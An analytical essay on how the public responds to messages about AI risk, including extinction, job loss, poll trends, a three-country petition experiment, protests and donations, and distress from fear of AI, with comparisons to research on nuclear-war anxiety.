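Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If a system's abilities doubled every year, they would be about a thousand times greater after ten years, but many people would guess a far smaller number. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this bias makes scenarios of very rapid AI progress seem unrealistic to people. The bias is well established, but it mainly affects when people expect superintelligence to arrive. It would also make them underestimate how soon AI could take their jobs, so it can't easily explain why messages about jobs did better.

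The most convincing explanation is that people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. Anyone can imagine losing a job, and a parent can imagine a chatbot harming her child, but a machine takeover is harder to relate to because nobody has lived through one. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that stories about a single victim raised concern more than statistics did.

*The Day After* is an awkward case for this argument, because the paper lists it among films that mobilised the public, and nuclear war was also an extreme and mostly unfamiliar danger. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is reasonable, but many of the around one million people who protested against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982 were too young to remember the war.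 A threat to everyone can evidently mobilise a large minority, even if most people do nothing.

The authors admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

### Whether concern about extinction has grown

Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote that there was "no strong evidence for growing public concern" about existential risks. They cited polls in which the share of people concerned about losing control of AI stayed at about 60%, and data showing that few people searched Google for "AI extinction".

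By autumn 2026, that claim looked less secure. Quinnipiac's poll found 73% concerned about human survival, and Politico's found similar concern. But neither pollster had asked the same question a year earlier, and some of the earlier polls covered Europe too, so the rise from 60% to 73% could come from different wording or from comparing different countries. The 2026 polls show that concern about extinction is widespread. It may well have grown, but these polls can't establish by how much.

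The survey answers do count against the idea that most people refuse to consider extinction. Someone who couldn't bear the thought could easily have said she was not concerned, but only a quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents did.

The more important part of the argument has held up better, because widespread concern has still not made AI a priority for voters.

### The case for stating the risk plainly

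Nate Soares, who spoke at the Harvard event, has urged people who share his fears to state them without embarrassment. He argues that listeners are likely to treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and more likely to take it seriously if the speaker talks about it as an obvious and serious problem. This is plausible for conversation, but a test with short written messages can't settle it, because they don't convey a speaker's manner.

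Campaigners who want to prevent superintelligence also need people to support policies that would prevent it. A voter worried about her job may ask for retraining or a tax on robots, and neither would stop a company from building a dangerous system. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and legal liability, which could also reduce the larger risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they admit a campaign could stall after winning something minor, such as age limits for chatbots.

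A campaigner who talks about jobs but mainly fears extinction may also lose her audience's trust, because she may look manipulative if they find out. This doesn't apply to someone who is worried about both.

The evidence for plain warnings is not strong either. Soares at Harvard and ControlAI in its briefings spoke openly about extinction and had some success, but their audiences had agreed to listen and were much easier to reach than the general public. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans said slowing AI development would be good, but they had heard about job losses and hacking as well as catastrophe, so warnings of catastrophe may not be the reason for their view.

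The two approaches may suit different people. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger brought many people into AI safety, but consider these people unusual. A message that moves one person in a thousand may be enough for a campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers, but a campaign to make AI a leading issue in an election has to reach people like Maria.

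### A petition experiment in three countries

A stronger test would give people a real opportunity to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The experiment dealt with the economic effects of AI and automation and did not mention extinction, so it comes closer to testing the theme that won in the Seismic study.

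Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions with similar messages on Change.org.

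| Change compared with the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement clearly changed what people wanted but did not make them noticeably more willing to sign. The claim in Battiston and colleagues' title that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential" is too broad, since only the optimistic and balanced statements had that effect. With groups of about 3,000 people, the experiment could also have missed an increase of one or two points after the pessimistic statement.

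People might have been unmoved because they already believed most of the statement. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The politician's promise to protect workers may also have made a petition seem less necessary. Either way, a message about jobs can increase support for a policy without increasing signatures, and a study that only ranks messages would not show this.

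The gap between intention and action was much larger than any difference between the statements' effects. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when they received a link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues couldn't connect the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so their results on mobilisation rely on stated intentions.

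Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found that the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. About half of them said they had become politically active on the subject or would do so, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

An experiment could compare a message about extinction with one about jobs by counting real signatures on the same petition, but it would have to be large. If 3% of people signed after one message and 4% after the other, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would also depend on the petition, since the jobs message might draw more signatures for protecting workers and fewer for banning superintelligence.

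### Protests, votes and donations

People's behaviour in 2026 fits the pattern Fiske described for nuclear war. PauseAI's largest protest and the Future of Life Institute's petition attracted very few people compared with the tens of millions of Americans who say they are very concerned, and hardly any voters said AI had driven their vote in the midterm elections. This doesn't prove that people were avoiding the subject, because most people don't protest about issues they consider more urgent either.

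The local ballot measures on data centres, nearly all of which opponents won, are the main exception. Trippenbach and colleagues would probably point out that electricity bills and water supplies are the kind of concern people can relate to their own lives. Another possible explanation, based on Witte's model, is that a local ballot gives voters a simple action with a direct result. If enough of them vote against a data centre, nobody builds it. Americans have no comparable way to vote on superintelligence. The two explanations are hard to separate because both the threat and the remedy were local.

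The total amount donated is a poor measure of public worry. In 2021, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a gift then worth about $665 million, as much as 6.65 million people would raise by giving $100 each. The number of small donors or paying members would be more informative. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend donation and membership data over internet searches for tracking how much people care, but they present none. Opponents of regulation also have money, and by 2025 they had set up several political action committees to help elect sympathetic candidates.

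### Distress

Some people neither act nor put the subject out of their minds, but fear and action can also go together. A student who took leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and went to work for the Center for AI Safety told Forbes in 2025 that she feared she might not live to graduate because of advanced AI. Stories like hers show that such fear can change someone's life, but not how common it is.

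Reported fear alone is not clinical evidence of an anxiety disorder. To diagnose generalised anxiety disorder, for example, a clinician looks for excessive worry that has lasted at least six months, is hard to control, and causes serious distress or interferes with daily life. Answering "very concerned" in a poll doesn't establish any of these. Questionnaires on AI anxiety provide better evidence, but they aren't enough for a diagnosis, and a high score may reflect fear of losing a job.

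Deaths and breakdowns linked to chatbots may show that using AI can harm vulnerable people, but they don't show that fear of superintelligence does. One such case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news about his case.

Research on nuclear war had the same gap between striking cases and typical ones. In clinical interviews, some people described deep fear of a nuclear holocaust, while surveys found little everyday worry. Fiske couldn't tell whether this fear was unusual to the people interviewed or hidden in everyone. Finding out would have required in-depth interviews with a representative sample, which she thought nobody had yet done. Such interviews would also suit research on fear of AI.

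Even a reliable link between fear and poor mental health would be hard to interpret. People with more anxiety about nuclear war tended to have lower self-esteem, less social support and higher drug use. The fear might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have been more likely to dwell on the threat. To tell which, researchers would have to measure people's mental health before they became afraid.

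Asking people whether their fear affects their lives would be a better starting point than the usual questions about concern. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily functioning. These are self-reports, not diagnoses, but they are much closer to a measure of distress.

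Campaigners often recommend action as a remedy for fear, but the evidence on nuclear anxiety is not very encouraging. In one study that Fiske reviewed, people who favoured disarmament reported the most thought, worry and anxiety about nuclear war. People who believed nuclear war was quite possible but impossible to prevent, and who concentrated on doing good in the meantime, reported little anxiety. Worry may have led people to support disarmament, so the study doesn't show that taking action fails to help. But it does suggest that people can feel calm because they have given up on preventing the danger.
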